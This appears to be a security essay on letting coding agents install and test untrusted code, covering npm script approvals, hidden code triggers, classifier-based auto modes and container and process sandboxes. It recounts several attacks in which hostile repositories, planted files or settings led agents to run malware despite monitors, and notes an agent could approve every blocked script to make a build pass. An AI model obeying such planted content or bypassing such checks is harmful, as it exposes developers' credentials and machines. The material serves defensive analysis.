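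Every command that might run a script has to respect these approvals. The release notes list one fix that closed "three enforcement gaps" in the approval system and another that extended the system to commands for removing, deduplicating and repairing packages. The guarantee depends on npm's developers having found all such gaps.

It also depends on people reading what they approve. Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) quotes the security researcher Paul McCarty, who expects many developers to approve blocked scripts blindly because their priority is a working build. An agent told to get a project working has the same incentive. It can edit the approval list itself, or run the single npm command that approves every pending script, unless something outside the agent prevents it.

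### Python, Rust, PHP and pnpm

Other package managers run code at different moments, so their options are not exact equivalents of ignore-scripts.

| Package manager | Option | What it stops | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| pip (Python) | only-binary, set for all packages | Building downloaded packages from source | Packages with no prebuilt version for the machine |
| Cargo (Rust) | No general option to skip build scripts | Nothing during a build | Not applicable |
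| Composer (PHP) | no-scripts and no-plugins | The project's own scripts, and plugins | Setup steps, and packages that need a plugin to install them |
| pnpm (JavaScript) | On by default since version 10; ignore-scripts covers the project too | Dependencies' scripts, or all install scripts with the flag | Native modules and tools that download programs during installation |

Python packages come in two forms. A wheel is already built, and pip installs it mainly by copying files. A source distribution contains code that builds the package, and pip runs that code on the user's machine. Pip may run it even when the user only asks to download the package, because it needs the build code to work out the dependencies. The `--only-binary` option makes pip refuse source distributions from the package index. It doesn't help when a developer installs a stranger's project from a cloned folder, because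 pip has to build the project to install it.

A Rust package can include a build script, a program that Cargo compiles and runs before it compiles the package. Widely used packages rely on these scripts to detect features of the machine or to compile C code, so most sizeable projects would not build without them. Cargo can download dependencies without running their build scripts, so the developer can inspect the scripts first. To build an untrusted Rust project safely, the developer needs to isolate the whole build.

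Composer runs scripts declared by the root project, but never those declared by its dependencies. Robert presents this as a design choice that spared PHP the problem npm has just fixed. But an untrusted repository is itself the root project, so its scripts run unless the developer disables them. Composer plugins can also run code during installation. Composer requires an allowlist for them, but the project supplies that list, as with npm's approvals.

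pnpm made the change well before npm. Robert checked the publication dates in the registry and found that pnpm 10, which blocked dependencies' scripts by default, came out in January 2025, 18 months before npm 12. PackageGate shows that the early version of that protection was incomplete, since Git dependencies could still run their "prepare" scripts.

Some package managers download packages without running any of their code. Go's tool for fetching packages works this way, and Java packages from the Maven Central repository are passive archives. A developer may still run the code later.

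Disabling install scripts can interfere with legitimate JavaScript tools. Guo and colleagues name husky, patch-package and Prisma as examples that use these scripts. Packages with native code may not work until someone compiles them. Platform One's *NPM CI Lifecycle Script Security Controls* describes how a software platform for the US military sets ignore-scripts and blocks Git dependencies. It notes as a drawback that the flag also blocks scripts defined by the platform's own users. npm 12's approvals are less disruptive because the developer can let one package compile itself and keep the rest blocked.

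### How much malware needs an install script

The best argument for the flag is that malicious npm packages most often start through install scripts. Guo and colleagues collected 6,420 malicious package versions, nearly all published between 2021 and 2025, and had three experts review them. An install script was part of the attack in 72.2% of the versions, and most of these used "preinstall" (61.2% of all versions). An older study they cite found install scripts in only 2.2% of all npm packages, so disabling them affects much of the malware but few legitimate packages.

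That doesn't mean the flag neutralises 72.2% of malicious packages. Guo and colleagues report that 1,362 versions had no malicious JavaScript at all outside their install scripts. Subtracting these from the total with malicious install scripts gives three groups:

| Type of malicious package | Share of versions | Effect of ignore-scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack entirely in the install script | 21.2% | Stops the attack |
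| Malicious install script and malicious JavaScript files | 51.0% | Removes the automatic trigger but leaves the files |
| No malicious install script | 27.8% | None |

In the second group, the outcome depends on what happens after installation. Guo and colleagues often found malicious code in index.js, the file that loads by default when a program imports an npm package. If a package's malicious code is in that file, a test that imports the package could run the code minutes after the flag blocked the install script.

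Python malware depends even more heavily on installation. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a detection system that found 219 malicious packages on PyPI, Python's public index, over three months. Of these, 94.4% attacked during installation and 4.2% when a program imported them. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) analyzed 370 malicious packages and recorded install-time execution 155 times and import-time execution 25 times. Installing a wheel instead of a source distribution, when one is available, therefore removes the usual trigger.

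All of these figures cover only detected malware. Scanners check install scripts closely, so malware that starts in other ways may be underrepresented. The npm figures also count package versions rather than victims, so a campaign that published hundreds of near-identical packages counts for more than one hijacked package with millions of users.

The shares are also likely to change now that npm blocks these scripts by default. Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of the malicious versions made no attempt at evasion, which they attribute to the lack of scanning before publication. Attackers had little reason to try anything harder than an install script. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* (2026) reports that a new wave of Shai-Hulud, which affected hundreds of npm packages in early June 2026, had already moved beyond standard install scripts. Isaac Evans, head of the security company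 Semgrep, told Infosecurity Magazine that he welcomed npm's new defaults but expected attackers to look for "the next trusted layer".

The flag is still worth setting. It has almost no downside for a package without an install script, and it stops many existing attacks. Robert reports that on 17 June 2026 attackers used install scripts in more than 286 malicious versions of 57 packages belonging to Mastra, a JavaScript project. With ignore-scripts set, installing one of those versions would not have run its script.

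But the flag does not make installation safe. PackageGate showed that npm could run untrusted code without launching a script. Even when the flag works, it mainly delays running the code after it is downloaded. A company that downloads packages to scan them can use that delay to find malicious ones. A coding agent usually runs the tests a few seconds later, so the delay does little to protect the developer unless someone inspects the packages or the tests run inside a sandbox.

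For the stranger's library, the developer should therefore set ignore-scripts for the whole installation and keep Git and remote dependencies disabled. If the tests then fail because a package needs to compile native code, the developer can review that package's script and run it separately in a sandbox that holds none of the seven assets. Approving all the pending scripts to fix one failed build would lose most of the benefit.

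## Code that runs without an install script

An agent that has skipped a package's install script will usually run the package's code soon afterwards, in the tests. No setting can prevent this, for a reason that takes three premises:

1. The agent's task requires it to run the repository's tests.
2. The tests, their configuration and the code they import are programs, and the repository's authors chose what goes into them.
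3. Running a program means executing whatever its authors put into it.

No option that leaves the tests running can keep untrusted code from running. npm can skip install scripts because many packages work without them, but an agent has to run the tests to learn whether they pass.

The argument shows that hostile code can run, but not that it can reach anything valuable, so restricting a test's access to files, secrets and the network could still limit the harm. Telling hostile tests from harmless ones is much harder, because ordinary tests also open files, start other programs and connect to servers.

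A developer can ask the agent to read and edit the repository without running any of its code. The agent then has no way to check its patch, and if it still has a terminal, it may run something from the repository anyway.

### What starts the code

Test files are only one of the places where a repository's authors can put code that runs by itself.

| Kind of trigger | Example | When the code runs |
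|---|---|---|
| Import | Statements at the top level of a Python or JavaScript module | When any program loads the module, before it calls a single function |
| Test-runner configuration | conftest.py, a file that the Python test runner pytest loads automatically | Before the first test, and even if the user only asks for a list of tests |
| Build file | next.config.js, the settings file of the web framework Next.js, which is itself a program | When a build or a development server starts |
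| Compile-time code | A Rust procedural macro, a function that the compiler runs to generate more code | During compilation, including an error check that produces no finished program |
| Git configuration | A setting that names a program for Git to use when it looks for changed files | During an ordinary Git command, such as a status check |
| Editor task | A Visual Studio Code task set to start when the folder opens | When the user opens the folder and trusts it |

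Someone who reads every test file could miss conftest.py, since no test has to refer to it. Code that runs on import is even harder to avoid, because a program can't use a library without loading it.

Attackers already combine these triggers. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign against developers in which hostile repositories posed as Next.js projects and as technical assessments for job applicants. Some ran an editor task when the developer opened and trusted the folder. Others hid code in a copy of a common JavaScript library, and that code ran when the developer started the development server. In a third group, a server module sent the process's environment variables to the attackers as it loaded, then ran the code they sent back. All three routes led to the same backdoor, so a developer who refused to trust the folder in the editor could still infect the machine by starting the server.

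An agent asked to get such a project working would take the same steps as the developer. Setting ignore-scripts would have blocked none of the three routes. Environment scrubbing would have reduced what the server module could send, but the module would still have run.

### Reviewing the code first

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a repository built to get past someone who reads it before running it. Hall and Engelbrecht published the demonstration in June with 0DIN, a Mozilla network that researches security flaws in AI systems.

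The repository looked like an ordinary Python project. A setup script fetched the harmful command from an internet record that the attacker controlled, so the command itself was not in the repository. Hall and Engelbrecht asked Claude Code to get the project running. The agent ran into a routine error and followed the project's documented fix, which ran the script. The attacker gained an interactive command line with all the permissions of the developer's account.

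A suspicious reviewer could have rejected the project because its script contained the instruction to run whatever came back, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far in claiming that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch this. But legitimate installers also download and run code, so a reviewer who rejects every such script will reject many legitimate projects. Looking up the record doesn't establish that the project is safe, because the attacker can keep the record harmless during the review and change it afterwards without altering any file in the repository.

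The demonstration covers one agent and gives no success rate, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack would work. It does show that any review works only if the code that runs is the code somebody read. That condition fails if a program can fetch more code while it runs, if the repository contains a compiled program that the reviewer can't read, or if the reviewer skips the dependencies.

### Running only trusted tests

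The developer could instead delete the library's tests and write new ones, which would remove hostile test files like those Zhu and colleagues planted.

However, the new tests have to import the library, and importing it runs its code. An import was enough to trigger the server module in the campaign that Microsoft found. The test runner may also load a configuration file from the library's folder unless the developer moves the tests elsewhere.

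Even the program that runs the tests usually comes from somebody else. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, cites jqwik, a Java test engine whose maintainer added an instruction in 2026 telling coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. The attack used text rather than code, but anyone who ran tests with jqwik was also relying on the same maintainer's code.

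### Letting a model judge each command

A second model could check each command before the agent runs it. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and Codex has a similar mode, auto-review, for requests that would otherwise need a person's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions, which receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged ones. Anthropic withholds the contents of files and web pages from the classifier so that hostile text in them cannot influence its decision.

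There is good evidence that this works better than asking people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one ordinary permission request was secretly replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026.

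In July, the AI Now Institute published a study of commands that look harmless, unlike the dangerous-looking ones in the experiment with testers. Its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added a program that stood in for malware. They also added files that presented the program as part of the project's routine security checks. They then asked each agent to perform security testing on the library.

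| Agent and mode | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 | Ran the planted program without asking for approval |
| Codex in auto-review | GPT-5.5 | Ran the planted program without asking for approval |

Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 identified the added files as foreign to the official geopy project, or Opus 4.8 found that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but the agent ran the program anyway. The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether geopy contained any prompt injection attempts, and neither found any.

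The study gives no success rate, saying only that the researchers successfully repeated the attack numerous times. It therefore shows that the attack can work on two vendors' products, but not how often it would. The Hacker News (2026) adds that both modes were optional at the time, that no sandbox separated the program from the host, and that nobody had reported criminals using the method.

Willison (2026) describes a later attack that needed no persuasive text. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got Opus 5, running in auto mode, to unpack an archive and then run code that imported a standard Python module. The import also loaded a hostile file from the archive. In a few runs the agent detected the malicious process and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

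Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version succeeded in three of five runs, and two variants succeeded in three and four of five. These samples are tiny, and the results are compatible with those of Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each but did not include this one.

Running a stranger's tests is an especially hard case for a classifier of this kind. The command is the same whether the tests are harmless or malicious, and the classifier doesn't receive the test files that the agent has read. The actions Anthropic blocks by default include running code cloned from external repositories. But the classifier also considers what the user asked for, and by default it trusts the repository the agent is working in. The agent can't do its job unless the classifier allows the test command, which runs the stranger's code.

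Milanov and Khlaaf conclude that an agent should not read untrusted data if it can execute arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI accepts that a better model won't fix the flaw, but he blames a common setup that puts untrusted data, command execution and sensitive access in one process, guarded only by a classifier. His answer is more useful to a developer who needs to run the tests, because they can't do that while following AI Now's advice, but they can run them in an environment that holds no secrets.

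### Code that runs when an agent opens the project

A classifier can only judge the actions a model requests, and some of a project's code can run before the model receives any request. *Before the first prompt* (2026), a study of Claude Code and Codex by the monitoring company Datadog, describes how this happens. The agent asks whether the user trusts the folder. If the user accepts, the agent loads the project's configuration and starts any programs the configuration specifies, before the user types a first prompt.

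Datadog examined three ways for a project's files to start a program in that interval:

| Project file | What it can start | Approval needed after the user trusts the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's project settings, .codex/config.toml | A local MCP server | None |
| Codex's hooks file, hooks.json | A hook | The user must review the hook's definition |
| Claude Code's project settings, .claude/settings.json | A program in the repository that takes the place of Git | None |

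MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A local MCP server is a program that the agent starts on the developer's machine, so a project that defines one can choose what the agent runs. A hook is a command that the agent runs at a set moment in a session, such as its start. The Claude Code route worked because the agent ran Git at start-up to learn about the repository, and the project's settings could change PATH so that the agent ran the repository's own "git" instead.

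OpenAI has restricted Codex hooks in stages. According to Datadog, version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from untrusted projects. Version 0.129.0 began skipping each new or changed hook until the user had reviewed its exact definition, and version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at start-up. The review doesn't cover the contents of scripts that a hook runs, so a user can approve an innocent-looking definition that starts a hostile script. It also didn't extend to MCP servers, so Datadog could get the same effect without a hook.

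Anthropic has mostly fixed the cases in which a project could act before the user decided whether to trust it. Nizry found in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that Claude Code ran a Git status check before it showed the trust prompt, and the project's Git configuration could name a program to run during that check. Anthropic removed the status check from start-up in version 2.0.34, but Nizry found that other Git commands still ran too early and one could also start a program. Version 2.0.71 fixed the remaining problem in December 2025. Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors had fixed the same kind of flaw years earlier.

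Git normally writes a fresh configuration file when it clones a repository, so an attacker using this flaw would usually have had to supply the project as an archive or copied folder. Claude Code's project settings file has no such protection, because it is cloned with the repository. The OSV advisory *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* reports that Claude Code read these settings before deciding whether to show the trust prompt, so a repository could select a permissive mode in which the prompt never appeared. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.53.

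A trust prompt may give the user very little information even when it appears at the right time. In May 2026, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* compared the trust prompts of four agents. In all four, acceptance was selected by default, and accepting started the MCP servers defined by the project.

| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
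| Gemini CLI (Google) | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | No | No |

Claude Code's older prompt warned about MCP servers and let the user trust a folder while keeping them switched off. Anthropic declined Adversa AI's report, reasoning that a user who trusts a folder consents to its whole configuration. Adversa AI doesn't dispute that boundary, but argues that users can't give informed consent to something the prompt leaves out. Anthropic now documents a separate approval prompt for servers in the project's .mcp.json file, though some sessions skip it. That prompt may not solve the problem, because in the version Adversa AI tested, the project's own settings could supply the approval.

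In automated jobs, nobody is there to answer a prompt. Adversa AI found that Claude Code's official GitHub Action started the project's MCP servers without showing one. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that Google changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust in such jobs after researchers bypassed restrictions on what the agent could execute.

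Anthropic's position is consistent with the argument about tests, because a developer who lets an agent test a project has already agreed to run its code. But the trust prompt is then little help with a stranger's library, since the developer has no basis for saying yes. Datadog recommends treating the decision to trust a project like a decision to run its setup script, and opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. Even if the developer leaves the library untrusted in Codex, the first test run will execute the library's code under the developer's account.

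## Containers and process sandboxes

If an agent has to run untrusted code, the developer can still restrict what that code can access. A container gives the code its own view of files, processes and the network. A process sandbox, like those built into coding agents, leaves the laptop's files in place and has the operating system restrict which ones a command can use. Both share the laptop's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw can let the code escape either one.

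### How a container is built

Linux has no single feature called a container. Red Hat's *Hardening Docker containers, images, and host* describes Docker containers as essentially a wrapper around two kernel features, namespaces and control groups. Docker is the best-known container software, and it adds further limits. When a developer asks it to run a library's tests, the main steps are:

1. Docker's command-line tool passes the request to the Docker daemon, a background program. The daemon normally runs as root, the account with administrator rights over the whole machine.
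2. The daemon prepares an image, a packaged set of files that becomes the container's file system.
3. A smaller program, the container runtime runc, asks the kernel to set up the restrictions. It also mounts any host directories the developer wants to share, which makes them appear inside the container.
4. runc starts the tests, and every process they start is under the same restrictions.

| Mechanism | What it limits | Example |
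|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | What a process can see | The tests see the container's files and processes, not the laptop's |
| Control groups | How much a process can consume | A runaway test cannot use all the laptop's memory |
| Capabilities | Which of root's powers a process has | Root inside the container cannot load new code into the kernel |
| System-call filter | Which requests a process can make to the kernel | The kernel refuses a request to change the system clock |

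On Linux, a process namespace hides processes outside the container, a mount namespace gives the container its own view of the file system, and a network namespace gives it its own network connections. A user namespace can map root inside the container to an ordinary account on the host. Docker supports user namespaces but leaves them off by default, so root inside a default container is the same account as root on the host, restricted only by the other mechanisms.

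Control groups prevent a container from bringing down the machine by exhausting its memory or processor time, if someone sets a limit. They do not stop one container from reading another's data, as Docker acknowledges. None of the seven assets on the example machine depends on them for protection.

Capabilities divide root's powers into separate permissions. Docker gives a container only a few of them, so a process that becomes root inside the container still can't do most of what root can do outside it. Tests that run under an ordinary account inside the container have even fewer permissions.

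The system-call filter uses a kernel feature called seccomp. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls. Docker describes it as "moderately protective"; a stricter filter would break more programs. Docker changes the filter as attacks appear, and now blocks io_uring, an interface for fast input and output, because attackers could use its flaws to break out of containers. With the filter, hostile code can reach less of the kernel, but any call the filter allows may still lead to a bug.

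Some of these limits overlap, so a mistake in one doesn't always give the container more power. For example, a container normally lacks the capability to mount a file system, and the filter also blocks the mount system call.

### What a container guarantees

If the kernel, runtime and configuration are correct, a container prevents the code inside it from reading or changing the host's files and processes, except those the developer has shared with it.

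The configuration is the condition the developer controls most, but that control can be lost to an untrusted repository. Many projects include a Dockerfile, which is a recipe for building an image, or a .devcontainer folder, which an editor uses to build a development environment. A .devcontainer folder can specify which host directories to mount and which extra privileges to grant. If the agent uses the repository's configuration, whoever wrote the untrusted code also decides how it is confined. The developer should supply the container's configuration and treat the repository's version as untrusted code.

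Docker warns that the default capabilities and mounts, which a developer can check, may provide incomplete isolation, either alone or combined with a kernel flaw. It still concludes that its containers are "quite secure" by default, especially if the processes inside run without root privileges.

### What an ordinary container leaves open

Hostile code often has no need to escape, because the developer has already given the container what the code wants. Five kinds of access are common:

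- Outgoing network access. Docker connects containers to the network by default, so the tests can send anything they can read to a server of their choice.
- A writable project directory. The tests can change the real project files, which the developer may later run on the host.
- Mounted credentials. Developers often share folders that hold cloud keys, registry tokens or SSH keys so that their usual tools will work.
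- Secrets in environment variables. A Docker container does not inherit the host's variables, so it behaves like a strict allowlist, but developers can pass secrets in.
- The container engine's control socket. Some projects need it because their tests start databases or other services in containers of their own.

The control socket is the most dangerous of these. Programs use it to control the Docker daemon, which can start a container with write access to the host's whole file system. Docker therefore advises that only trusted users should control the daemon. Mounting the socket in a container gives the code inside roughly the powers of root on the host, even though every namespace and filter still works as designed.

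Many developers give their own account access to the Docker socket so that they can use Docker without a password. An agent running on the host under that account, and any test it starts there, can then send commands to the daemon. Docker's rootless mode runs the daemon without root privileges, which reduces the risk to roughly what the developer's account could already do.

The next table applies this to the example machine. In the narrow setup, the agent stays on the host and runs the tests in a container that shares only the working directory with the host. In the convenient setup, the developer puts the agent in the container, mounts the home directory, passes in the usual environment variables and forwards the SSH socket so that Git works. Neither setup restricts the network, and the table's results hold only if nothing escapes the container.

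| Asset | Narrow container | Convenient container |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud key | Absent | Readable in a variable |
| Database password | Absent, unless a project file contains a copy | Readable in a variable |
| Package-registry token | Absent | Readable in its file |
| SSH agent socket | Absent | Usable |
| Model API key | Absent | In the same container as the tests |
| Private source code | Readable and writable | Readable and writable |
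| Integrity of the host's files | Protected outside the working directory | The home directory, with its start-up files, is writable |

The narrow container fully or almost fully protects five assets, and most of the sixth. The convenient container protects very little, even though it uses the same Docker and kernel.

The developer can improve on the narrow setup by mounting only the stranger's library folder, so that the library's tests can't read the private project's source code. This works for the first part of the job, but once the agent has adapted the private project to use the library, testing the result requires running both in the same place.

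Keeping the agent on the host also carries a risk. The agent needs a way to command the daemon to start containers, and hostile text could lead it to misuse that access. A small program that starts one fixed kind of container, and accepts no options from the agent, avoids giving the agent the socket.

### The runc flaws of November 2025

The runtime condition has failed in runc, the default runtime for Docker, Podman (another container tool) and Kubernetes (a system for running containers across many machines). *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) describes three flaws in runc, all of which could lead to a full escape from the container.

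A few files in /proc change how the kernel behaves for the whole machine, and runc is supposed to keep a container from writing to them. This protection failed because a hostile configuration could make runc act on the wrong file while it was setting up a container.

| Flaw | What runc was doing | What runc failed to check |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | Covering sensitive files so that the container could not use them | That the harmless file it used as a cover was genuine |
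| CVE-2025-52565 | Connecting the container's console | That the terminal it connected was genuine |
| CVE-2025-52881 | Applying security labels to the container's process | That it was writing to the right file in /proc |

The third flaw also let an attacker stop runc from applying the right AppArmor or SELinux label to a process. These Linux security systems use labels to decide which rules apply, and they can restrict a process even when ordinary permissions would allow an action. Sarai therefore did not count on AppArmor or SELinux to protect against the first two flaws, although each system's default rules would have blocked one of them. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces the third flaw to an incomplete fix for a 2019 flaw.

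All three attacks required a container with a custom mount configuration. According to Sarai, people who did not run untrusted images were not exposed, but an attacker could also supply the configuration in a Dockerfile. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), a summary from the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, likewise rates the risk as much lower for organisations that use a controlled set of vetted images.

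A coding agent can easily fall outside that safer group. If it builds the stranger's Dockerfile to get the project working, the stranger supplies the configuration that the attacks needed. Running the same tests on the same unpatched laptop would not expose the agent to these flaws if the developer had chosen the image and mounts.

runc's developers fixed the flaws in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3, with more than 20 patches. They also audited every other place where runc writes to a file, because any of them could have had the same weakness, and found no more problems. User namespaces would have stopped the first two attacks if host root had no place in the container, and so would running the container's processes without root's privileges. For the third, Sarai recommends rootless containers, in which runc itself has fewer privileges.

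Rashidi lists an earlier flaw of this kind, from 2024, in which runc accidentally left a container with access to a directory on the host. He also describes a benchmark in which capable AI models found and exploited known weaknesses that researchers had deliberately built into containers.

### Process sandboxes inside coding agents

A coding agent may run dozens of short commands in a minute, so spending a few hundred milliseconds to start a container for each one causes a noticeable delay. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give this as one reason containers are poorly suited to agents on a developer's machine. They also point out that developers have to manage container images and often can't use administrator rights freely.

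Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for its Bash tool. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, which relies on namespaces and doesn't need root. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, an operating system framework that checks a process's actions against a set of rules. The restrictions also cover any child processes that a command starts.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the sandbox's default rules. Sandboxed commands can write only to the working directory but can read almost the whole computer, including the usual locations of SSH keys and cloud credentials. Their network traffic must pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, which blocks each address until the user approves it. They also inherit the agent's environment variables unless the user turns on scrubbing.

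Commands in the Bash sandbox can read nearly all of the host's files unless the developer blocks specific ones, whereas a new container has none of those files until the developer shares some. The sandbox's default for network access is much stricter. If a test can read a secret, the network restriction may be the only thing that stops the test from sending it off the laptop.

The next table shows what a test could reach through a sandboxed command on the example machine. The tighter settings block reads of the home directory outside the project, turn on Claude Code's environment scrubbing, and add an optional system-call filter that blocks local sockets.

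| Asset | Default settings | Tighter settings |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud key | Inherited in a variable | Removed from the variable |
| Database password | Inherited in a variable | Probably still inherited, since the scrubbing targets Anthropic and cloud credentials |
| Package-registry token | Readable | Blocked |
| SSH agent socket | Reachable if the optional filter is missing | Blocked |
| Model API key | Inherited if it is in a variable | Removed from the variable |
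| Private source code | Readable and writable | Readable and writable |
| Integrity of the host's files | Protected outside the working directory | Protected outside the working directory |

The sandbox may also fail to start. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs, so the developer has to add an exception. If a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. The `failIfUnavailable` setting prevents Claude Code from starting in those cases.

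Some commands can run outside the sandbox even when the sandbox is working. If the sandbox causes a command to fail, the agent can ask to retry it outside, under the ordinary permission rules. Docker commands don't work inside the sandbox, so Anthropic suggests adding them to a list of commands that run outside it. A developer who does this should expect any Docker command the agent runs to have the daemon's full power. Another setting lets the sandbox run inside an unprivileged container, but Anthropic warns that this setting weakens the sandbox considerably and should be used only when something else provides the isolation.

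Both bubblewrap and Seatbelt depend on the host's kernel. Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's lightweight Linux sandbox, does too, and they exclude kernel vulnerabilities from the attacks it is meant to resist. A process sandbox doesn't use runc or the Docker daemon, so the November 2025 flaws don't affect it, but a kernel flaw may.

### Anthropic's claim of full isolation

Anthropic announced the Bash sandbox in October 2025. The company's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) claimed sandboxing ensures that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated" and can't affect the user's overall security. It added that a compromised Claude Code could not steal SSH keys or contact an attacker's server.

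The company's documentation describes something narrower. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* sets out which parts of a session each kind of isolation covers:

| Part of the session | Built-in Bash sandbox | Whole agent in a sandbox, container or virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and their children | Inside | Inside |
| Tools that read and edit files or fetch web pages | Outside, under Claude Code's permission rules | Inside |
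| Local MCP servers | Outside, with no sandbox restrictions | Inside |
| Hooks | Outside, with no sandbox restrictions | Inside |

A prompt injection acts on the model, which can use all of these tools, but the rules around Bash don't cover the others. Microsoft's attack exploited this gap through the Read tool.

The promise about SSH keys also depends on the network rules, because a sandboxed command can read the keys by default. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out, and that its proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. A developer who approves GitHub for package downloads may have removed the restriction that kept the keys on the laptop.

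Anthropic disclosed some of this in its October 2025 announcement, explaining that a sandbox needs both file and network restrictions because a compromised agent could send SSH keys off the machine without the network restrictions. It also introduced a hosted version of Claude Code in which the whole session runs in a sandbox and the Git credentials stay outside. "Fully isolated" fits that product better, but Anthropic used the phrase in the section about the Bash tool.

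Anthropic's documentation has become more cautious about sandboxing. An earlier edition, *Sandboxing*, said the sandbox "ensures your system remains secure" under prompt injection, even though the same page listed file tools among the things the sandbox did not cover. The later edition drops that claim and describes sandboxing as "not a complete isolation boundary". Anthropic now also advises that the Bash sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work.

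A fair version of the original claim is that the operating system limits what a sandboxed shell command can do, whatever persuaded the model to run it. That limit is valuable because an agent would run a hostile test file through such a command. The announcement's only measurement, an 84% reduction in permission prompts during Anthropic's internal use, shows added convenience and is not evidence about attacks.

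To cover the other tools, the developer can run all of Claude Code inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies the bubblewrap or Seatbelt restrictions to the whole process. The runtime is still a research preview. The agent then shares a sandbox with the tests, so the tests can reach the model key and configuration files that the agent needs to work. Running the tests in a second, narrower sandbox inside the first would block their access to some of these.

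### Whether a container is a security boundary

Security engineers have long said that containers are not a security boundary. In September 2026, the security company Depthfirst went further and declared that "Containers are no longer a security boundary". According to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*, the company argues that AI systems are making kernel flaws much easier to find and exploit, and that Linux distributions are slow to deliver fixes. Because all containers on a machine share its kernel, it says, code in one container can exploit such a flaw to take over the machine and every other container on it.

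Depthfirst supports this by counting 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. That count exaggerates the danger because the kernel's maintainers assign a vulnerability number to almost any fixed bug that might affect security, and most of those bugs do not provide a way out of a container. Depthfirst also sells AI-based security, so it benefits from the alarm. Delays in fixing individual flaws are better evidence.

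| Kernel flaw | Fixed in the main kernel | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail, CVE-2026-31431 | 1 April 2026 | Disclosed on 29 April, with a working exploit within 24 hours and reports of attacks by 30 April |
| GhostLock, CVE-2026-43499 | April 2026 | Several long-term Linux releases still lacked the fix in early July |
| CVE-2026-80521 | 6 August 2026 | No fix in Ubuntu's affected releases by 23 September, when exploit code was already public |

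The dates for Copy Fail come from UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability Copy Fail* (2026). ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw* reports that GhostLock had been in the kernel since 2011, and that its discoverers claimed their exploit worked 97% of the time and could escape containers. The last row comes from The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026).

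A system-call filter helps with some of these flaws. Copy Fail used a specialised interface to the kernel's cryptography that few programs need, and Docker changed its default filter to block that interface. GhostLock used ordinary calls for coordinating threads, and blocking those would break much legitimate software.

A working kernel exploit does not always let an attacker escape a container. In Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends*, a tester describes using the Linux kernel flaw Copy Fail to become root almost immediately inside a container on OpenShift, Red Hat's container platform. He then tried to reach the host, but other layers of protection stopped him. University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), however, treated the same flaw as a container escape and told administrators to patch container hosts as soon as possible. The Red Hat test shows that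 extra restrictions can matter, but one tester's failed attempt on his own company's product does not guarantee that they will prevent an escape.

Cybernews describes another 2026 kernel flaw, which an attacker could exploit only with the capability to administer the network. Docker doesn't grant that capability by default, but a container needs it to set up its own firewall. A developer who adds a firewall this way therefore gives the container a capability that attackers need to exploit such flaws. Setting the network rules from outside the container avoids this problem.

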